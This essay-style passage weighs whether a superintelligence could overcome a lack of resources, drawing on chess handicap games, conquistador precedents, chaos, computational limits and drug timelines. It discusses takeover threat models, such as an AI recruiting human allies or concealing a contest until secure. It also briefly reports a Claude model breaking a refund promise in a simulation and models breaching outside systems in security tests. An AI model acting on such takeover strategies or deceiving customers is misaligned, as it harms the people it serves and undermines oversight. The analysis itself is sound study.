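Some people in the industry think a handover to AI is coming whether or not it is a good idea. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), an unnamed developer at a large AI company says permanent rule by AI isn't the outcome he would prefer, but he sees no alternative once superintelligence exists. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this belief the "silent consensus" and says he despises it. In *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture, he presents his objections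 as his own views and not OpenAI's.

The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) describes Ball's main evidence against that consensus. He thinks that if someone had described today's AI to its believers five or ten years ago, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is a fair criticism of their timing but weaker evidence about the eventual outcome, since the number of horses in England was still growing decades after the first railways opened.

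Ball concedes that he could be wrong if autonomous AI companies start to beat those run by people. That would test the competition claim much more directly than anything in biology, although such companies might win by being cheaper or faster rather than more intelligent. The pressure to delegate is already visible among people who oppose a handover. Mills notes that Amodei has said democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. The Straits Times reports that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code in September. A company that insisted on having people do more of that work would fall behind competitors that didn't, unless the same rule applied to all of them.

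## How far intelligence can make up for a lack of resources

An intelligent agent can still lose to a less intelligent one with more soldiers, money or allies. The claim that a more intelligent process beats a less intelligent one therefore depends on how large a disadvantage in material, allies or position a given lead in intelligence can overcome. It also depends on whether larger disadvantages take disproportionately more intelligence to overcome. If they do, a superintelligence that began with almost nothing might stay weak for a long time. Otherwise, a large enough lead in intelligence could make up for almost any shortage.

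Nobody knows how to measure how much intelligence can make up for a lack of resources in countries or companies. Chess is the best substitute because it has a precise scale of skill and an old custom of giving odds, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces.

### What a chess rating predicts

The physicist Arpad Elo designed the rating scale that most chess players use. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, that player's expected score per game is

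expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players expect 0.5, and a player who is 200 points ahead expects 0.76. An 800-point lead gives 1/(1 + 10⁻²) = 1/1.01, or about 0.99, so the stronger player should take 99 points from a hundred games.

The blogger titotal used these ratings in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* to measure the effect of a handicap. Magnus Carlsen, the best human player, had a rating of 2,853, and the chess program Stockfish had an estimated 3,549. titotal's own rating was about 1,100, which implies a roughly one in 1.3 million chance of beating Stockfish. When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish won about half the time. Without a rook, it went about fifty games before losing one, and without a knight it won every game.

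titotal's method was to swap pieces whenever possible. Players traditionally count a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. A full army is worth 39 points and an army without its queen is worth 30, so the human starts with 30 percent more. Once both sides have exchanged all their bishops and knights, the totals are 27 and 18, and the human has 50 percent more. The board is also emptier, which leaves the stronger player fewer ways to set a trap.

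The same handicap is worth much less to a weak player. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (the title below grandmaster), 600 to a good club player and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because the child will soon give a piece away. Resources help most when their owner knows how to use them. Humanity's combined wealth and armies would be an enormous advantage over a hostile machine, but only to the extent that people could coordinate them.

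### Giving grandmasters a knight, a rook or a queen

Stockfish's developers built it to play well from an equal position, which is a different skill from recovering from a bad one. The volunteers behind another engine, Leela Chess Zero, have trained neural networks specifically to play with a piece missing. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) shows how much this helped. In March 2024 an ordinary Leela network started without a knight against the grandmaster David Navara and lost 7–3. In December a specialised network played Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, with the same handicap and won 9.5–4.5. Both networks were far better than any human at normal chess, so general strength wasn't enough without training in how to play from behind.

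The table shows the main results since then, with the engine's score first.

| Handicap | Human opponent | Time for each player | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, former US champion | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 3.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, then world number two | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 8.5–0.5 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, a leading blitz player | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 9.5–4.5 |
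| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 22–9 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3 minutes + 1 second | 14–20 |
| Queen | Levy Rozman, international master | 5 minutes + 3 seconds | 2–3 |

Kaufman, who runs the engines on his home computers, reported several of these results on a chess forum. Nakamura had already lost 14–2 with an extra knight, and Kaufman (2025) writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that he expected a rook to make more difference than it did. Kaufman (2025) reports Rozman's narrow win in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. In the fastest games, even an extra queen isn't enough for most strong players. Starting without its queen, the engine won 338 one-minute games, drew 50 and lost 58 against players with online ratings above 3,000 (Blass, 2025, in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*).

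Xiong was the only winner of a $300 prize for outscoring the engine over thirty consecutive games after it had given up its queen for a knight. Several other grandmasters tried and came nowhere near an even score. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Xiong had a losing record on his first day and that practice against other versions of the engine had helped him. People facing a hostile AI might not have a chance to practise.

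### The price of a rook

The Jerusalem event, in November 2025, is especially informative because the players had plenty of time and prize money to play for. The engine scored 22 points out of 31, or 0.71. Running Elo's formula backwards gives

D = 400 × log₁₀(0.71 / 0.29) ≈ 155.

The engine's opponents had an average rating of 2,166, so without a rook it performed like a player rated about 2,321. If its normal strength is around 3,500, the missing rook lowered its performance by nearly 1,200 points. This figure is rough because engines get their ratings mainly by playing each other. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that nobody beat the engine at rook odds with an accuracy below 97 percent, as measured by another program, and that some players lost with an accuracy above 90 percent.

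Thinking time made a large difference. In blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top fifty, the same rook-odds engine performed at 2,909, almost 600 points better than in Jerusalem. Over sixty moves, the blitz players had about five minutes each and the Jerusalem players about two hours, or 24 times as long. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling of the humans' time lowered the engine's performance by roughly 130 points. The real figure may be somewhat lower, because many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers who were probably underrated.

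The ratings at which a human should break even with the engine can be used to check whether offsetting each extra pawn of material takes more skill as the handicap grows. In March 2025 Kaufman estimated these ratings for games of five minutes plus three seconds a move, on the scale of the chess site Lichess, which runs higher than official ratings. A human needed 3,200 with an extra knight, 3,050 with an extra rook and 2,550 with an extra queen. Kaufman has also estimated that these handicaps are worth about 3, 4 and 8 pawns. Going from a knight to a rook therefore lowers the break-even rating by 150 points for one pawn's worth of material, and going from a rook to a queen lowers it by 125 points per pawn.

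On these figures, the rate stays fairly steady as the handicap grows. With the traditional piece values, it worsens from 75 points per pawn to 125. Kaufman's values also depend partly on how the engines have performed, so the comparison is slightly circular. Either way, there is a limit to the handicap that intelligence can overcome. A player with only a king cannot win, however intelligent, because a king can't checkmate another king. Against a competent opponent with time to think, even a perfect player would reach the limit well before that.

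### Why chess may mislead

Evidence from chess could understate what intelligence can do, because both players know they are playing, both see the whole board, and neither can invent new pieces or persuade the opponent's pieces to change sides. titotal accepts that secrets, new technology and betrayal all favour the more intelligent side in real conflicts. One of titotal's readers added that a clever machine wouldn't let people find out there was a contest until it had secured its position.

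Chess could also overestimate how far intelligence can make up for a lack of resources. An engine that starts without its queen still has fifteen pieces under its full control. A machine that turned against its owners might start with nothing under its control, and would depend on people for electricity and for the computers it ran on. People who discovered the machine early would not have to take turns with it, as chess players do, and could switch it off, change its instructions or bomb its data centre. They could also get help from other AI systems, which the rules of a chess match forbid.

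The engine's tactics suggest that the most important of these differences is how complicated the contest is. Leela avoids exchanges and keeps the position complicated, because a one-point deficit matters less at 9 to 8 than at 5 to 4. Its human opponents do best when they simplify. If the same is true elsewhere, people should keep any contest with a machine as simple as possible, for example by relying on a switch that cuts the power rather than on a long negotiation.

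### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

People, unlike chess pieces, can change sides. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that tiny European forces conquered whole regions in the sixteenth century by winning people over to their side. He thinks a machine might take over in the same way, even if it started out weaker than the rest of the world combined.

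| Commander | Own soldiers | Opponents | Local allies | Epidemic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | About 500 at first | The Aztec empire, with several million people | 80,000–200,000 by the final assault | Yes, from 1520 |
| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 | The Inca empire, which was larger still | Some of the Inca generals | Yes, before he arrived |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 | States with their own cannon | Rivals of those states | No |

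Critics say that disease was the main cause of these conquests. Smallpox reached Mexico with a Spanish force that had come to arrest Cortés. By then he had taken the emperor hostage, and the disease killed his allies as well as his enemies. Kokotajlo thinks it helped him mainly by causing chaos. The case for disease is stronger in Peru, where an epidemic may have killed the previous emperor and so started the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Disease can't explain Albuquerque's success, although he had the more modest aim of holding ports rather than whole empires.

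Cortés could not have defeated the Aztecs without local allies. When he attacked their capital in 1521, Spaniards made up about 1 percent of his army or less, and the two sides had roughly similar numbers. The Tlaxcalans, his most important allies, had their own reasons for wanting the Aztecs defeated. Cortés's impressive achievement was acquiring such an army in two years. Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, calls military takeover "a diplomatic process", in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. In this respect conquest resembles shogi, a Japanese form of chess in which captured pieces join the captor's army.

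The Spaniards also had steel, horses and guns, which gave them a real advantage but didn't make them invincible. Their guns were slow to reload, so they fought mostly with swords, and many swapped their metal armour for the Aztecs' padded cloth. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment and trained them to use it.

In his view, experience was the missing factor. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent most of a century seizing ports and building forts along the African coast. The Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with invaders like these. But they could learn. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet emperor, rebelled and wiped out four columns of their reinforcements, though he failed to retake the capital.

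Since the two sides presumably had the same native intelligence, we can't use the conquests to measure how large a material disadvantage greater intelligence could overcome. They show that a modest lead in weapons and know-how can become overwhelming if a side with fewer resources can recruit its opponents' enemies. Kokotajlo suggests that superior intelligence might do for a machine what experience did for Cortés. That is plausible, since intelligence includes the ability to learn quickly. A machine could also learn from written histories of past conquests, but so could its opponents.

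Luck probably played a part too. Kokotajlo estimates that six to twelve other expeditions wandered the Americas, found little and died of hunger or other causes. He says Cortés and Pizarro nearly did the same. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four reached Mexico. Anyone who studies only the successful conquerors will overestimate how often a small force wins.

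### Do the cleverest people have the most power?

If intelligence easily made up for a lack of resources, the cleverest people should end up with much of the world's money and authority. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Overall, men with higher scores earned considerably more. But above about €60,000 a year, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of about 115. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income.

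An average IQ of 115 among top earners is unsurprising. If ability and wages both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.4, the top 1 percent of earners would average about 1.07 standard deviations above the mean in ability, which is very close to the Swedish figure. The flat stretch is surprising, because on the same assumptions ability should keep rising from the ninetieth percentile of wages, where men would average only about 0.5 standard deviations above the mean, to the top.

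The University of Amsterdam (2023) quotes the explanation that luck and family background probably matter a great deal at the top, and notes that the research covered only men, only Sweden and only cognitive skills. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* disputes the general pattern, finding that the link between ability and earnings gets steeper near the top. Until economists work out why the results differ, the plateau is fairly weak evidence that more intelligence stops helping. Income is also a poor measure of power, and some very intelligent people prefer mathematics to better-paid work in banking.

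The pattern is similar in leadership. In 2017 the psychologists John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Simonton studied 379 managers who had taken an intelligence test and whose colleagues had rated their leadership. Ratings rose with IQ up to about 120, then began to fall. The researchers' theory is that people find it hard to follow a leader who thinks very differently from them, so the best level depends on the group's intelligence. The study measured how colleagues saw the managers, not how much the managers achieved. A machine that understood this effect could explain itself more simply, as a good teacher does.

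People who expect superintelligence to be very powerful reply that differences in intelligence among humans are too small to test the claim. On Yudkowsky's scale, which runs from a mouse to minds far beyond ours, the top earner and the average earner are at nearly the same point.

Chess supports this reply. When only humans played, experts would have said that a master with an extra rook was certain to win a slow game. Their centuries of evidence all came from human players. A superhuman player then showed that an extra rook often isn't enough to beat it. Someone who studies only human careers could make the same mistake about the advantage of money or political office.

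But if the gap between humans is too small to be evidence about superintelligence, then the victories of brilliant generals and the fortunes of clever investors don't support the claim either.

### Can a mind that starts with nothing acquire means?

Kurzweil claims that intelligence will find its own means of acting on the world, which implies that a machine's lack of resources is temporary. The machine would have to get money, gain access to other systems and find some way to move physical objects. AI systems can already do a little of each.

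Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year. In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average. It was sometimes dishonest, for example when it promised a customer a refund and didn't pay it. An earlier Claude model did worse with real customers in 2025, when it ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. Staff talked it into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and the shop lost money.

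Multiplying $500 by sixteen every year would produce more than $8 billion in six years. A vending machine could never sell that much, so the owner would have to keep finding bigger businesses, each with more capable competitors. The fact that a good manager can grow a small sum fairly quickly is weak evidence that one could turn a large sum into control of an economy. Software also generally can't open a bank account in its own name, so it would need a person or a company to hold the money.

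General-purpose language models are also getting better at controlling robots, but they are not yet reliable enough to keep a power station running. For now, an AI system that needed physical work done would do better to hire people.

During security tests in 2026, models from several companies got into real outside systems, though people can usually cut off that access once they notice it.

People supplied the money, robots and computers that these systems started with. A more capable system would probably also start with resources from people. A company that wanted it to run a business would give it a budget, accounts and permission to hire. Its position would then be closer to that of Cortés, who had ships and soldiers and could use a king's name, than to that of a lone adventurer in a strange country.

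A superintelligent machine that had to acquire everything for itself would be in most danger early on. It would need to gain resources faster than people took them away, while still depending on those people for power and hardware. It would reach what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for world domination, only at the end of that process. Its intelligence would help it get there, but people who noticed early could stop it by ordinary means, much as titotal beat Stockfish by swapping pieces.

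## Where thinking stops helping

Even a machine with plenty of money, computers and allies would face problems that more thinking couldn't solve. Some systems are too sensitive to small changes to predict for long, some calculations may take too long on any computer, and some facts come only from experiments. Hardly anyone denies these limits, but people disagree about how close we already are to them. The distance matters because limits far above human ability would leave a superintelligence plenty of room to outdo us.

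### Why better measurements buy so little

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a mind that knew the position of everything in the universe and every force acting on it. For such a mind, Laplace wrote, nothing would be uncertain. But no real mind can measure anything perfectly, and in a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. An error that starts at size δ and grows at rate λ reaches δe^(λt) after time t. If Δ is the largest error that still leaves a prediction useful, the prediction lasts for

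t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Because of the logarithm, extra precision gains very little time. Measuring a million times more precisely divides δ by 10⁶, which adds only ln(10⁶)/λ, or 13.8/λ. If errors double every day, λ is 0.693 per day, so the gain is about 20 days. Gaining another 20 days would require instruments a million times more precise again.

The same thing happens faster in pinball. Heninger (2023) calculated that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the disks. An error the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk after 12 bounces, and measuring a million times more precisely would delay this by fewer than nine bounces.

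Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits what any mind can do, because quantum physics rules out perfect measurement. They think some human behaviour may be impossible to predict, since single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. That would make people harder to manipulate, but they say nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

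They also make a large concession by accepting that a superintelligence could often predict averages where it couldn't predict individual events. A casino can't predict a single spin of the roulette wheel, but it still makes money every year because it can predict the average result.

### Two weeks or a month of weather

Meteorologists have long put the limit for day-to-day weather forecasts at about two weeks. The formula overestimates how far ahead we can forecast the weather, because the smallest errors in the atmosphere grow fastest. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how tiny disturbances in physics-based models grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first added four days, the second two, the third one and so on, the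 total would never exceed eight days.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit on weather forecasts using GraphCast, an AI weather model. For 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the recorded starting conditions to make the forecasts better match the weather that actually followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 percent. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, some skill lasted for 33 days.

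Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, since finding the right starting conditions required knowing the outcome. The adjustments might also have cancelled out GraphCast's own mistakes instead of correcting the measurements. To test this, Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to a second model, Pangu-Weather. The adjustments reduced its error at four days by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast, so they probably corrected some errors in the measurements and cancelled out some of GraphCast's own.

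AI weather models also mostly fail to reproduce the rapid early growth of tiny errors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. The version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version that moves one hour at a time, small errors grow much more like they do in physics-based models, and its forecasts are useful for only two days. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found that four newer models still miss the fast early growth. Tests that rely on such models may therefore make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Vonich and Hakim suspect instead that small errors affect large weather patterns less than meteorologists thought, because their forecasts matched real weather.

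Whoever is right, weather can be forecast only weeks ahead, so even a superintelligence won't be able to predict whether it will rain on a particular day next year. But there was still a lot of room to improve forecasts within that limit. AI models already outperform the best physics-based ones on many measures, using a tiny fraction of the computing power.

### Have AI forecasters reached a ceiling?

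Nobody can calculate a λ for elections or wars. The best available test is whether forecasts stop improving as forecasters get more intelligent.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments where a team of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, competes with a team of the best AI bots to predict future events. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

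| Tournament | Bots' average score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the spring score a margin of error from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots may already have been slightly ahead. The summer gap is smaller. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93 percent of the time. But Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot.

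Another test compares AI with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. It also pointed out that one earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had been shown.

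Copying the market is a surprisingly good strategy. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters had reliably beaten the market prices they were given. The superforecasters and the best AI system came closest. Prices may already reflect nearly everything anyone can know about these questions, leaving only luck. Or there may have been too few questions to detect a small advantage.

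The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't do much better than trained human teams has held so far, but it has barely been tested, because the bots only caught up this year. If AI keeps improving at mathematics but stays level with the Pros at forecasting for several more years, that will be much better evidence of a ceiling.

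Human forecasters may keep improving too. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant made human forecasts 24 to 28 percent more accurate. These comparisons also provide little evidence about forecasts of the distant future. The Metaculus spring tournament scored 297 questions, all due to be settled within five months.

### Steering needs less foresight

A driver who can't predict the traffic half an hour ahead can still get home by adjusting along the way. Suppose a pinball player knew the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre and could nudge it after every bounce. The error would grow to half a millimetre before the next nudge corrected it. Without nudges, it would grow to more than a metre after six bounces.

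The online post *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* uses this idea against Heninger and Johnson. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, can swing chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. The post also objects that people live in the same chaotic world and still make plans that work, so chaos can't rule out a mind that plans better. The argument from chaos would hold only if people had already found nearly all the useful regularities, which is very hard to show.

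Another reply is that an intelligent agent can avoid chaos. One commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* expects a capable AI to choose plans that don't depend on predicting chaotic events. A commenter on *You can’t predict a game of pinball* argues that people, too, usually do better by staying out of situations in which only a genius could succeed.

These replies considerably weaken the argument from chaos. But steering requires access to the system and repeated chances to correct mistakes. An AI running a company would have both, while one that planned to seize power in secret might have only one chance, and its opponents could correct their own mistakes.

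### Problems too hard to compute

In some problems, the number of possible answers doubles with every item added. A standard example is 3-SAT, where the task is to set a row of switches on or off to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. With 300 switches there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Checking whether one combination works takes almost no time.

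NP is the class of problems whose answers a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of those it can also solve quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different. If they are right, no method can solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, however intelligent its inventor.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis went further, holding that the hardest 3-SAT problems with n switches take at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. If that were true, faster computers would help about as little as better thermometers help weather forecasting. The best methods known before 2026 took about 1.31ⁿ steps in the worst case, so a computer a million times faster could handle only about 51 more switches in the same time (ln 10⁶ / ln 1.31).

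In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis by finding a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that people posted simpler proofs within days. If the exponent were, say, the square root of n, a problem with 10,000 switches would take 2^100 steps instead of 2^10,000, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. Whether P equals NP remains open.

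Researchers had relied on the hypothesis for about a quarter of a century, so its failure is a good reason to distrust unproved limits on what a mind can do. But AI has proved limits too. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP. They show that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent for every large grid of numbers, so more intelligence won't help anyone find one.

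Even a proved limit may matter less than it seems, because it concerns the hardest cases. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve problems like 3-SAT with millions of true-or-false variables, since practical problems usually have structure they can exploit. A superintelligence would also only need to find better answers than its rivals, which would face the same limits.

### What thinking can do when checking is cheap

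The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Live Science* reported that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, which adds up to about a century of continuous work by one agent. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit, saying OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. A computer has checked the proof, so we can know it is correct without settling the dispute.

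Easy checking is also a large part of why so many agents were useful. Meteorologists use versions of the same equations, but the proof doesn't let them forecast even an hour further ahead. To forecast further ahead, they need better measurements, and chaos limits how much those help.

In November 2026, mathematicians and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the feats on Yudkowsky's 2007 list. The list also included cures for cancer and ageing, but a computer can't check a proposed cure the way it can check a proof.

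### Thinkism and the falling apple

In a 2008 essay, Kevin Kelly used the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. He argued that no mind could discover how the body ages just by reading all the existing research and thinking about it. Someone has to do experiments, and those take as long as cells and patients take to change.

Yudkowsky's "That Alien Message", also from 2008, is the best-known argument on the other side. The story is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern, which turns out to be a very slow video from another universe. People have years to think between frames, and they work out a great deal about that universe's physics from the first few. Yudkowsky concludes that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would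 be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

Considering a hypothesis is much easier than confirming it. Near the Earth's surface, Einstein's corrections to Newton's theory of gravity are typically about one part in a billion. A webcam image a thousand pixels high shows a falling apple's position to about one part in a thousand. A reasoner therefore can't tell from such images which theory is right, and would have to build a better instrument or find other evidence. An ideal reasoner that weighed every possible theory, like Hutter's AIXI, would also need unlimited computing power.

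Yudkowsky is right, though, that people can badly overestimate how much data a task requires. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an old estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data. AI models now do it well with about forty years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search for a nearly identical past day, whereas the models learn general patterns and ignore much of the fine detail. But people still had to collect the enormous number of measurements in those forty years of data.

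### Why a new drug takes more than ten years

Drug development is a good test of Kelly's argument because it takes a lot of thinking at the start and then a long wait. In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues, most of them then at the drug company Eli Lilly, estimated how long each stage takes and how likely it is to succeed.

| Stage | Years | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a compound | 4.5 | 51% |
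| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1 | 69% |
| Phase 1 trial, mainly for safety | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase 2 trial, a first test of whether it works | 2.5 | 34% |
| Phase 3 trial, in many more patients | 2.5 | 70% |
| Approval and launch | 1.5 | 91% |
| Total | 13.5 | |

AI has helped most with the first stage. In about 18 months, the company Insilico Medicine used it to choose a target for a lung-disease drug, now called rentosertib, and to design the compound. If every project saved three years this way, the total would fall from 13.5 years to 10.5. If the first stage took no time at all, the total would still be nine years. Rentosertib's later stages have taken longer. Insilico began the project in 2019, and in 2025 it published results from a 12-week trial with 71 patients. Lung function improved in the group on the highest dose, but a trial that small can't show whether the drug should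 go on sale.

AI could save more by choosing better compounds. About 12 of every 100 drugs that enter trials reach the market, based on the table's figures. Doubling the phase 2 success rate would raise that to 23, although each drug would take as long as before. A 2024 review by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered compounds passed phase 1, well above the usual rate, but only about 40 percent of those tested in phase 2 passed. The phase 2 figure rests on very few drugs, but it suggests that AI had become better at designing safe compounds than at predicting which ones would work in patients.

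Some of the waiting is avoidable. In January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it that December, after a trial with about 30,000 people. Governments had paid for factories in advance, companies overlapped stages they normally do one after another, and the virus was spreading so fast that the trial soon had enough cases. Kelly is right that thinking couldn't replace the trial, but money and urgency shortened the process by years.

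### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* offers a useful way to combine these points. Economists ask how much extra output comes from one more unit of labour or land. Amodei asks the same question about intelligence. An air force needs both pilots and planes, and if it has run out of planes, another pilot adds nothing. He lists five things that can play the part of the planes:

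- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals take time to grow, even if robots do all the laboratory work.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Complexity that defeats prediction, as in chaotic systems.
- Constraints from people, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- The laws of physics, such as the speed of light.

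Amodei expects these factors to hold a very capable AI back at first. Over time, he expects it to find ways around many of them, such as designing better experiments, though it can't get around physical law. He argues that clinical trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many.

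By late 2026, the first part of this account looks right. AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, where most of the five factors hardly matter, and more slowly in medicine, where nearly all of them do. There is less evidence for the second part. Amodei predicted that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. At the speeds in the table, trials and approval alone take eight years, so only one round fits in a decade. Companies could test many drugs at once, but a treatment that builds on an earlier trial would still have to wait for its results, unless AI also made trials much faster.

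### AI engineers and AI chief executives

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that extra intelligence adds least to long-term strategy. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, they imagine one company with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and another in which AI does everything. They doubt the second would have much of an advantage. Sophisticated methods beat simple rules over the medium term, but further ahead the world becomes so unpredictable that both do about equally badly.

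Barak and Edelman's evidence includes Swedish military test scores. Doctors averaged 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.85 for the chief executives of large companies and 0.6 for mayors. The chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that boards would choose people with much higher scores if processing information quickly were the key to running a company.

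This is fairly weak evidence about machines because the scores, like the other comparisons between people, cover only the human range. A reader of the essay also objected that scientists often need long-term plans. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew it would work, and Grigori Perelman eventually completed the proof. Another reader pointed out that an AI would need to find only one strategy that people couldn't match.

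Barak and Edelman were right about engineers, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. They also stressed that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, which describes the mathematics of 2026 very well.

They were less accurate about how hard it would be to train AI for longer tasks. If each step of a plan has a 10 percent chance of leading to a dead end, only about 0.5 percent of fifty-step attempts succeed, so a system that learns from success has very little to learn from. When they wrote, this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, had achieved little outside games. Companies have since used it to build agents that often finish a day or more of software work. Software is a favourable case because agents can run tests along the way and catch mistakes early.

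Corporate strategy offers few tests like that. Managers may wait years to learn whether they were right, and they can't rerun those years with a different plan. AI systems have managed simulated vending machines for a year, but nobody has had time to compare an AI chief executive with a human one over a decade. Barak and Edelman's main prediction is therefore still untested, and boards may have to decide how much to delegate to AI before anyone can test it.

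## Whether intelligence can increase itself fast enough to be decisive

People can learn from their mistakes with AI only if the technology doesn't change too much in the meantime. If AI improves steadily, rivals have time to copy the leader, and governments have time to work out which decisions to keep. But if each improvement makes the next one come sooner, a small lead could grow until nobody could close it. I. J. Good argued that machines would design better machines, but his argument gives little indication of how fast this would happen.

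### Chalmers's version

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers broke the argument into stages. He used "AI" for human-level machines, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for machines at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
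3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers added "absent defeaters" to every line of his argument, to allow for wars, disasters and deliberate decisions not to build such machines. He used "soon after" to mean within decades and "before long" to mean within centuries.

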